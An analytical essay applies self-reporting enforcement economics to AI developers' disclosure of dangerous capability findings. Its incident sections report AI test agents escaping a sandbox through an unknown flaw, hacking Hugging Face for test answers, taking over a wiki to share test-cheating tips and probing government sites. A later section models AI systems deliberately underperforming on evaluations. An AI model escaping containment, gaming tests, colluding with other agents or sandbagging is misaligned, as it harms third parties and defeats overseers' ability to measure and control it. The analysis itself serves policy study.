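# How strict restrictions can be before AI developers stop reporting dangerous findings

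## What a report can trigger and how developers can avoid it

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually before anyone outside the company has used them. A company is often the first to learn that its model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, and for a while it may be the only one that knows. Governments want to hear about such results, and some want to restrict the model in response. Harsher restrictions give the company less reason to report what it finds.

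A developer's own test might suggest that an unreleased model can carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, when nobody outside the company has seen the result. If reporting it brings a halt of many months while rivals carry on, the developer may do better to keep quiet, or never to have run the test. A useful rule has to trigger something between a long halt and nothing, because a report with no consequences does the developer little harm but leaves everyone else as exposed as before.

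In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the news prompted the Trump administration to act as gatekeeper for the industry. Anthropic chose to disclose the finding, and the next developer with a similar one will know how the government responded.

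### Tests, thresholds and findings

A dangerous-capability test gives a model tasks that would do harm in the real world, such as breaking into a computer network, and records how many it completes. Testers want to measure the model's full ability, so they often remove the protections that apply to ordinary users. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a test of hacking ability at OpenAI in July 2026. The researchers switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with serious hacking, and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

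A threshold is a level of ability or a kind of behaviour, fixed in advance, at which a result starts to matter. A threshold finding is a test result or incident showing that a model has, or may have, a capability or behaviour that someone defined beforehand as dangerous. The definition includes incidents because of cases like OpenAI's, where a test meant to produce a score also led to a break-in. It includes "may have" because test results are ambiguous. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out, and the developer is the first to judge which.

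Developers often set their own risk thresholds. California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident) but leaves the thresholds to the companies. For hacking ability, a June 2026 executive order has federal agencies set the threshold in a classified process, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

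### Who can attach a consequence

A company can set its own restrictions, as OpenAI did when it promised to stop development at "critical", the top risk tier in its safety policy, until its controls improve. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the July break-in may have reached that tier. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in training.

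SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a pledge to pause at a given threshold now seems to be a duty under California law. This gives a company that is still drafting its framework a reason to promise little. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expects to reach its own threshold soon can lawfully move it.

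Developers could also make binding agreements with one another, though none is in force. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole field. According to Axios, their reason is that competitive pressure keeps any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

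Governments can write the consequences of a report into law beforehand or improvise, as the US government did in the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the Anthropic restrictions. Nolan describes a process with few rules and little transparency. Under such conditions, a developer deciding whether to report a finding has to guess the consequences.

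### From a confidential report to a halt

The possible consequences run roughly from mild to severe.

| Consequence | What the developer has to do | What it mainly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | Tell an authority what the test showed | Staff time and the risk of a leak |
| Notice period | Wait a fixed time between telling an authority about the model and releasing it | Sales during the wait |
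| Added safeguards | Install filters, monitoring or tighter security | Engineering work, and customers who dislike the filters |
| Limited release | Offer the model only to approved users | Most of the market |
| Halt for one developer | Stop training, internal use or release until it meets stated conditions | Revenue, research time and ground lost to rivals |
| Halt for all developers | Stop, along with every rival | Revenue and research time, but less ground lost |

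Everything from the notice period down is a triggered restriction, meaning a limit on the developer's work that follows from a threshold finding. A confidential report does not by itself limit that work, but it can contain a lot of information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities as well as actual harm. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would receive this safety information, but only governments would receive the commercially sensitive details of training.

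The order in the table is approximate. A two-week halt may cost a company less than a permanent filter that drives away paying customers. A halt for all developers is the most drastic step for the industry, but the developer whose finding triggers it may prefer it to halting alone, because its rivals stop too.

The activity a restriction covers also matters, because a restriction on release would not affect how developers use models internally. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own models, and to run more capable models in-house than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for release.

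### Four ways to escape

A developer can avoid a restriction in four ways, and three of them require no secret.

A developer can avoid having a finding to report by not testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. SB 53 comes close to this for models in internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. A developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. It isn't entirely free to skip assessments, since it must follow a framework that describes how it assesses the risk, but it writes that framework itself.

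Weak testing is harder to spot, because the developer can report the result truthfully. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack once in twenty tries, on average. A tester who makes 50 independent attempts will see at least one success about 92 per cent of the time. A tester who makes ten will see none about 60 per cent of the time, and can honestly write that the model did not complete the attack. Leaving the filters on or giving the model poor tools also lowers the score. Tests can be weak without anyone intending it, and a company that allows one week for testing before a launch will tend to get weak ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has argued for periodic reporting partly because an upcoming launch gives developers a reason to rush.

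A developer can also test thoroughly but still describe the result as below the threshold. Definitions of danger use terms such as "expert-level" and "materially", and evidence near the threshold will often support either reading. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A defensible reading in the company's favour is therefore lawful. OpenAI's reluctance to say whether the July break-in was "critical" may be an example of this, or the question may just be hard, and outsiders can't tell which.

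The remaining way to avoid what a report triggers is to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and tell no one. Reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections address this method most directly, because it leaves behind a test log, a missed deadline and employees who know about both. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce its law. Those channels can reveal a hidden result, but they are much worse at revealing a test that nobody ran or a fiftieth attempt that nobody made, since no document contradicts the company's account. Counting reports doesn't help either, because a drop in the number could mean that the models have become safer or that the tests have become weaker.

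A heavy fine for failing to report may therefore do less on its own than it seems to, because it discourages only one of the four ways to avoid a report, and a developer that fears the fine can test less. Checks on the testing itself cover more of these ways. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, to run its own evaluations. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although the auditors will check whether a developer met the law's framework requirements rather than repeat its tests.

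Developers do not always try to avoid the restrictions a report can trigger. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do although no law required it to. OpenAI's disclosure in July is weaker evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had made the breach public five days earlier and had already gone to law enforcement. But neither company faced a government rule under which disclosure would trigger a predetermined halt.

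### The law in December 2026

The main laws on advanced AI models require several kinds of report, but none automatically restricts a model because of a threshold finding. California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, send the state regular summaries of any assessments of internal use, and report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These incidents mostly involve harm already done. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* impose similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents, and take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act also bars large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but that ban depends on a filing and a fee,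 regardless of test results. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so any restriction is discretionary. The US federal order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation and disclaims any power to license models or clear them in advance, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

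The developer with the hacking result therefore has very few obligations. In California, a bad score on a hacking test is not an incident if nobody was harmed. The developer must send the state a confidential summary some months later if the result is part of an assessment of internal use, and it must publish a summary if it releases the model. After that, no one has to do anything more unless the developer's own framework requires it.

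Legislators had a reason for this restraint, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes as an evidence dilemma: early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late ones may leave the public exposed. The paper says SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. With light consequences, developers risk little by reporting, but protecting the public then depends on the company's goodwill or on an official improvising a response.

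How strict a triggered restriction can be thus depends largely on rules that nobody has made yet, though some are now in draft. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced a group of bills for the 2027 session, which White describes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers may spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research, and SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*.

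## Calculating the strictest consequence a developer will still report

In the early 1990s, economists studied a version of this problem in which a firm has spilled a chemical into a river, nobody else knows, and the authority wants the firm to report it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that a violator who weighs the consequences will report if the sanction for reporting is no more than the expected sanction for staying silent. The condition is r ≤ ps, where r is the sanction for a violator who reports, s is the sanction for a violator who stays silent and is caught, and p is the chance of being caught.

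Suppose the fine for a concealed spill is $10 million and the authority discovers one spill in five. Concealment then costs a firm $2 million on average, so it will report if the fine for reporting is at most $2 million. A reduced fine of exactly $2 million doesn't weaken deterrence, because a firm deciding how carefully to store its chemicals still faces the same expected cost per spill as before. The authority gains because it no longer has to inspect firms that have confessed. If it charged $3 million for reporting, no firm would report. If it charged $1 million, they all would, but a spill would cost them half as much as before.

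Malik independently published a similar analysis in 1993. *Optimal Monitoring to Implement Clean Technologies When Pollution Is Random* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2007) reports that in Malik's model, collecting penalties costs money, and inspectors sometimes clear guilty firms and condemn innocent ones. But under those conditions, self-reporting doesn't necessarily make regulation cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell explain why when they discuss administrative costs: an authority that receives reports has to process and collect from every violator, not only those it catches.

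The chance of discovery also differs between violators. Suppose three firms face chances of 2, 20 and 50 per cent, with the same $10 million fine. Their limits are $0.2 million, $2 million and $5 million, so a reduced fine of $2 million would bring in the second and third. To bring in the first as well, the authority would have to cut the fine to $0.2 million for everyone, including the firm it had a 50 per cent chance of catching anyway. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, concludes that the best regime aims to bring in violators with a high enough risk of discovery and leaves some others silent. Regulators of AI developers should expect the same, because a company whose staff talk to journalists will report things that a small, secretive one won't.

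### Why a halt is harder to discount

The prospect of a fine deters firms from polluting a river, but collecting the fine doesn't make the river cleaner. The authority can therefore lower the fine for firms that report, down to ps, without losing any protection. A halt protects people after the danger is found, by keeping the model away from those who would misuse it. If the authority replaces a six-month halt with a two-week notice period so that developers will report, it gets the reports but loses most of the protection it wanted from them.

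Environmental economics offers a closer precedent than the fine. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) studies accidents that can still be cleaned up. Firms that report always clean up, while firms that stay silent do so only if caught, so each report directly reduces the harm. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, add a duty to self-report and enforcement powers to the standard model, and find that lower fines can then increase compliance. Both results favour leniency towards firms that report, because the authority gets cleanup or compliance, which is more useful than the fine.

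But if clean-up is expensive, the authority can lower a polluter's fine until the firm can bear the total. A developer that promptly reports a threshold finding has usually broken no rule and owes no fine, so the authority can reduce only the restriction itself. Unless someone pays the developer, every concession that makes reporting less burdensome also removes some protection.

### The reporting limit

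Let S be what the restriction costs the developer, in lost revenue, delayed research and ground lost to rivals. A developer that reports pays S. A developer that stays silent faces two possible losses:

- With probability p, the detection probability, the authority learns of the finding by another route. It then imposes a penalty F for concealment and the same restriction that a report would have triggered, so the developer pays F + S.
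- Whether or not the authority finds out, the unrestricted model may cause an accident. The developer's own expected loss from this is h. It covers lawsuits, lost customers and damage to the company's own systems, but leaves out any harm to strangers that the company will never have to pay for.

Silence therefore costs p(F + S) + h on average, and reporting is the cheaper choice when S ≤ p(F + S) + h. Gathering the S terms on one side gives

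S ≤ (pF + h) / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the reporting limit, the largest cost a restriction can impose before silence becomes cheaper than reporting. (Compensation that goes only to developers that report would add to the top of the fraction.)

The figures here are invented to show how the formula behaves, and real values of S and p could be very different. If the detection probability is 0.3, the concealment penalty is $1 billion and the expected accident loss is $0.2 billion, the limit is 0.5 / 0.7, or about $0.71 billion. A developer will report a finding that triggers a $0.6 billion restriction and hide one that triggers a $0.9 billion restriction. If the detection probability rises to 0.6, the limit becomes 0.8 / 0.4, or $2.0 billion.

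Doubling the detection probability nearly triples the limit because it raises the expected penalty and also cuts the developer's chance of escaping the restriction by keeping quiet, from 70 per cent to 40. Increasing the penalty has only the first effect. With detection still at 0.3, the authority would have to raise the penalty to $4 billion to reach the same $2.0 billion limit, and many companies could not pay that much. Kaplow and Shavell cap their sanction for this reason, since a fine larger than the violator's wealth adds no deterrence. *Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment* adds that the same sanction harms some people more than others, and that a higher chance of detection can work better than a large fine. A three-month halt could likewise ruin a company with one product but have little effect on a conglomerate.

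The limit depends on what the authority can do once it discovers a hidden finding. If it could fine a silent developer but not restrict its model, the limit at p = 0.3 would be only pF + h, or $0.5 billion. Suppose instead that developers that report must add safeguards, while those caught staying silent face the fine and a halt costing $2 billion. Silence then costs 0.3 × (1 + 2) + 0.2, so developers would accept safeguards costing up to $1.1 billion. An authority could defend the harsher treatment on safety grounds, because it has less reason to trust the safeguards of a company that hid a test result. But some of these halts would still be stricter than the model's abilities alone would justify.

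### How much protection each restriction buys

A mild restriction can protect people less than a strict one, even if every developer reports the findings that trigger the mild one and most try to avoid the strict one by staying silent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a notice period averts 20 per cent of the expected harm from a dangerous model, and that 95 per cent of developers would report a finding that triggers one. Added safeguards avert 60 per cent of the harm, and 80 per cent of developers would report a finding that triggers them. A halt averts 95 per cent, but only 30 per cent of developers would report a finding that triggers one. The authority catches a share p of the developers who don't report and applies the same restriction to them.

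| Restriction | Harm it averts where it applies | Developers that report | Total protection at p = 0.3 | Total protection at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 20% | 95% | 19% | 20% |
| Added safeguards | 60% | 80% | 52% | 55% |
| Halt | 95% | 30% | 48% | 68% |

Under the halt, 30 per cent of developers report. The authority catches three in ten of the remaining 70 per cent, which adds 21 points. The halt therefore applies in 51 per cent of cases and averts 95 per cent of the harm in those, which gives the 48 per cent. The notice period brings in the most reports in both columns and gives the least protection.

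Safeguards do slightly better than a halt at the lower detection probability, p = 0.3. The two tie if p rises to about 0.36, or if p stays at 0.3 but 35 per cent of developers, rather than 30, would report a finding that triggers a halt. Nobody can estimate either quantity to within five points, so an authority near this range can't tell from the arithmetic which rule is better. At p = 0.6 the halt leads by 13 points. The table probably understates this lead because it holds the reporting rate constant, whereas a higher detection probability raises the reporting limit and should make more developers willing to report.

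Late discovery weakens a halt more than it weakens safeguards, because fewer developers report under a halt and it therefore depends more on discovery. The table's figures are calculated as if a restriction averts as much harm after a late discovery as after a prompt report. But by the time a leak reaches the authority, the developer may have released the model or thieves may have copied it. Kaplow and Shavell note that early warning of a toxic spill makes it easier to limit the damage. If a late restriction averts only half as much harm, the halt's protection at p = 0.6 falls from 68 to 48 per cent, and safeguards again protect more, at 52 per cent.

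The table also treats all findings as equally dangerous. If developers report the mild ones and hide the worst, the share of harm that reports cover is smaller than the share of developers that report. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found something like this in the records of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Since 1995 the agency has waived or reduced the punitive part of its fines for firms that disclose and correct violations they discover themselves. Of the violations that firms disclosed themselves between 1994 and 1999, 91.5 per cent concerned reporting and record-keeping, compared with 17.0 per cent of those found through ordinary enforcement. Of 600 violations the agency publicised in one batch, 511 were failures by one telephone company to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

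Part of that gap exists because the policy excludes violations that caused or might cause serious harm, so the gap doesn't prove that firms were hiding their worst problems. A small selection effect would still matter a lot. If the 20 per cent of developers that stay silent under the safeguards rule account for half of the danger, total protection at p = 0.3 drops from 52 per cent to 39 per cent.

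### Deciding whether to test

So far the developer already has its finding. A developer can also avoid having one, and the calculation for that choice comes out differently.

In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company did a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never otherwise have known about. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use this case to introduce a model in which a firm first decides whether to investigate and then whether to fix what it finds. An investigation produces memos and data that can reach the regulator, so it raises the chance of a fine for any problem the firm leaves unfixed.

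Ordinary fines lead such a firm to investigate too little, even if the authority sets them perfectly for firms that do investigate. Say a problem does $5 million of harm, and the authority finds half of the problems that firms have investigated but only a fifth of the rest. With a $10 million fine, a firm that investigated expects to pay $5 million, which equals the harm. A firm that didn't investigate expects to pay only $2 million, so it saves $3 million plus the cost of the investigation.

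The same reasoning gives AI developers a testing limit. Let q be the chance that a test would produce a threshold finding, c the cost of the test, and p₀ the chance that the authority learns of the danger if nobody has tested. A developer that doesn't test expects to lose q(p₀S + h). It pays no concealment penalty, because it has concealed nothing. A developer that tests and reports expects to pay c + qS. Testing is worthwhile when

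S ≤ (h − c/q) / (1 − p₀)

With the earlier accident loss of $0.2 billion, a test that costs $10 million, a one-in-ten chance of a finding and p₀ = 0.1, a developer will run the test only if the restriction would cost it no more than $0.11 billion, compared with the reporting limit of $0.71 billion. A developer facing a $0.5 billion restriction would therefore report a result it already had but would choose not to run the test, so the reporting limit alone can't show that a restriction is safe.

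The concealment penalty F doesn't appear in this formula, so raising it won't lead to any more testing. In this model, a developer that intends to hide bad results doesn't test at all, because it would be paying for information that can only get it into trouble. In practice, developers do test, partly to find out what they can sell. This commercial benefit offsets c and raises the limit. It helps with hacking tests, which overlap with the coding skills that customers pay for, but probably helps much less with tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

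Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining firms that haven't investigated more than firms that have, whatever the latter fix or disclose. They concede that a regulator can seldom observe how hard a firm looked, and suggest judging this by how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it and what the firm did to correct it. An AI authority can use a simpler penalty, because it can check whether a required test took place. If it fines developers $100 million for a missing test and notices half of the omissions, the testing limit rises from $0.11 billion to $0.67 billion. This modest fine raises the limit so much because the developer owes it even if the model would have turned out harmless, so the one-in-ten chance of a finding doesn't reduce the expected fine.

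Another option is to give legal protection to companies that test, as American states have done with environmental audits. Guerrero and Innes compared state-level industries from 1989 to 2003 and found that keeping audit documents out of court, or granting limited immunity from penalties, tended to reduce toxic pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, because firms had less reason to prevent pollution. For an AI developer, the equivalent of sweeping immunity would be a promise that no test result will ever lead to a restriction.

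### When the score depends on the consequence

An authority that fines developers for a missing test will get a test, but not necessarily a good one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models dangerous-capability tests as a lower bound on what a system can do, because a test can prove that a system has an ability but can't rule one out.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build a theory on this asymmetry in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for dealing with people who know more than the rule-maker. Here the AI system itself has something to hide. It can pretend to be less capable than it is, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. An evaluator tests the system and then decides what to let it do.

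If more capable systems also have aims closer to the evaluator's, testing works as well as if the evaluator could observe their abilities and aims directly, because a capable system gains freedom by showing what it can do and a less trustworthy one can't imitate it. If more capable systems have aims further from the evaluator's, they prefer to look weak, and Bergemann and colleagues show that trying to draw out their abilities is futile. The evaluator then does best by giving every system the same permissions.

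Weak testing lets developers hide a model's ability in the same one-sided way. A rule that restricts models more tightly as their scores rise seems to put developers in or near the futile case, because the company with the most capable model gains most from a low score. This supports requiring some safeguards for every large model regardless of its results, so that less depends on the score.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, calculates how far scores fall. An AI system with a given ability chooses how well to perform on a test. Underperforming has a cost that grows with the square of the shortfall. A higher score makes later deployment less likely if the evaluator acts on it, and the system values deployment. Tian proves that the system's best choice is to score below its true ability by

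δ × B × ω × ν

where B is the value of deployment, δ is a discount for its lying in the future, ω is the chance that the score feeds into the decision, and ν is how sharply a higher score reduces the chance of deployment. If any of these is zero, the system performs fully. Suppose a system has an ability of 0.8 and the product is 0.2. It scores 0.6. If deployment becomes twice as valuable, it scores 0.4 with exactly the same ability.

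Tian says the framework applies beyond AI agents, and a developer running its own tests faces much the same trade-off. Using a score to set future restrictions changes the score, so an authority can't assume that results from a period when nothing depended on them will look the same under a binding rule. In Tian's example, the shortfall is the same at every level of ability unless the score hits zero, so an authority that knew the size of the shortfall could lower its threshold to match. But B differs between companies. A developer with more at stake in a launch would hold its score down further, and scores would no longer show which model is the most capable.

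An honest developer can also end up with a misleading score. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that advanced systems may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. It gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. If a model deliberately underperforms, its developer has no finding to report, and none of the incentives in the formula apply.

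Rules with several thresholds can also let a company pass by mixing models that each break the rule. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can keep non-compliant providers out of the market without driving out compliant ones. They prove that this is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant (along with a technical condition on boundary cases). Rules with several thresholds can easily fail to meet this requirement. For example, a rule might allow a service to succeed on at most 10 per cent of hacking tasks and at most 10 per cent of weapons tasks. One model succeeds on 15 per cent of the hacking tasks and none of the weapons tasks, and a second model does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a company that sends each request to one of them at random averages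 7.5 per cent on both counts and passes. The regulator can close the gap by banning everything that such mixtures could produce, but this also excludes some compliant providers.

### Where the assumptions give way

The reporting limit is calculated as if a company were one person adding up costs. Masaki Iwasaki's model, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, separates a manager, who may commit a crime, from a board, which may investigate it. In the model, lighter corporate penalties encourage the board to investigate and report, so crime falls at first. If the penalties become too light, the manager's own shares lose little value when the crime comes out, and crime rises again.

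An AI company has a similar division. The executive who decides whether a result counts as a threshold finding may have a bonus that depends on the launch, while shareholders bear the concealment penalty and the consequences of any accident years later. If that executive bears all of S but only half of F and h, the limit at p = 0.3 drops from $0.71 billion to $0.36 billion. Personal liability for the people who sign the reports would raise the limit again.

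The detection probability in the formula is the developer's own estimate. If the authority would discover 60 per cent of hidden findings but the developer thinks it would discover 30 per cent, the developer acts on the $0.71 billion limit. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some violators stay silent because they underestimate the chance of detection, and others because they know from their own circumstances that it is low. The authority must also recognise what it has discovered. Kaplow and Shavell therefore multiply the chance of an inspection by the chance that the inspector reaches the right conclusion. If the chance of discovery is 60 per cent and officials are as likely as not to read an ambiguous result as harmless, the effective detection probability is again 30 per cent.

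The value of p can also change over time. In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, Feess and Walzl (2006) model violators who learn more about their risk after the act and then decide whether to come forward. A developer can likewise wait to see whether anyone asks questions. Waiting has some value because the developer can report later but can't take a report back. Kaplow and Shavell propose a large discount for those who confess while the authority has little evidence and a small one once it has more. A short reporting deadline also discourages waiting.

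Developers can also spend money to lower p. In *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, Innes (2001) describes one advantage of self-reporting as the fact that violators who report don't try to avoid detection. An AI company could try to avoid detection by sharing a result with only a few people and keeping it off shared systems. That makes the danger worse, because the engineers who build the model's safeguards may not learn what the model can do.

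Most of this theory also assumes many small firms, as Rablen and Samuel (2021) point out in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*. They find that when there are only a few large firms, self-reporting can raise or lower compliance, depending on how concentrated the market is and whether inspections cost more at bigger firms. The most advanced AI models come from a handful of companies that build similar systems, so each company's decision affects the others. Once one of them reports that its model can carry out a new kind of attack, the authority knows to ask the others whether their models can do the same, and their detection probability jumps. But a halt that applies to only one company hurts it more when its rivals are close behind.

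Employees affect nearly every term in the calculation. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that a firm's discovery can get out when a disgruntled employee blows the whistle, a loyal one has to testify under oath, or someone anonymously sends documents to the agency. All of these raise p. Staff who care about safety can also make silence expensive for the company without leaking anything, by resigning or refusing to work on the launch. If that would cost the company $0.2 billion, the reporting limit at p = 0.3 rises from $0.71 billion to $1.0 billion.

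Such conviction might explain why Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do when no law required it. Under the formula, the most a developer would give up by reporting when there is no concealment penalty is h / (1 − p), or $0.29 billion on the invented figures. Anthropic may have expected a response that would cost it less than that, thought the news would attract customers, or cared about the danger for its own sake. How we should expect the next developer to behave depends on which explanation is right.

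## Estimating what a halt costs and how often silence is found out

The reporting limit has so far been based on invented figures for the cost of a restriction and the probability of detection. OpenAI's record since July 2026 is the best public evidence on either. Within three months, the company paused some of its work after three events, disclosed one dangerous test result within a day, and said nothing publicly about another incident until outsiders exposed it. No authority is known to have ordered any of these stops, so they were pauses rather than halts, and OpenAI set the terms of each.

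### OpenAI's pauses in date order

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the July breach and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models, running in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies were in contact. Because the breach was already public, OpenAI could decide only whether to identify itself before someone else did.

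Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success.) The company shut down the research prototype involved in the attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI didn't say when that hold began, but if it began on 21 July, it lasted 38 days.

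OpenAI could have stopped sooner. According to its technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, less than two weeks before the breach, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. It's unclear what OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required at that point. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, OpenAI had left questions unanswered, including how it had classified the models and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test.

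The next disclosure began inside OpenAI, and no leak or outside discovery seems to have forced it. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a broad goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave Axios the news itself. But the company was already under scrutiny. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks.

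OpenAI had promised to stop development at this level, but it paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). By 18 August it was also rewriting the framework.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model on 3 September, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

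The day after the launch, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site, and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It acknowledged the incident on 5 September and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

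On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. They presented evidence that AI agents had tried to hack three public data providers, including an Australian government website, and linked at least some of the wider activity they found to OpenAI's agents. Two days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Within hours it paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The agents had apparently gathered only public information, but OpenAI was worried enough to warn the agencies. It gave no date for resuming training and promised to do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition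 based on its own confidence rather than a threshold in the framework.

Transluce also reported a failed attempt to hack a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt when it announced the pause. The evidence appeared on 30 September in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), the researchers found the tactics consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but do "not confidently attribute" the attempt to the company.

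### Putting a price on a pause

The cost of a pause is how much worse off the developer is than it would have been without the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so it might have paid for some of them anyway. The rest of the cost comes from delayed revenue, idle computers, ground lost to rivals, and the reactions of investors and staff.

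OpenAI has published few figures. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", the closest it came in August to naming a competitive cost. It said its new monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The rest of this estimate uses invented dollar amounts, but the durations and the 20 per cent figure come from OpenAI's record.

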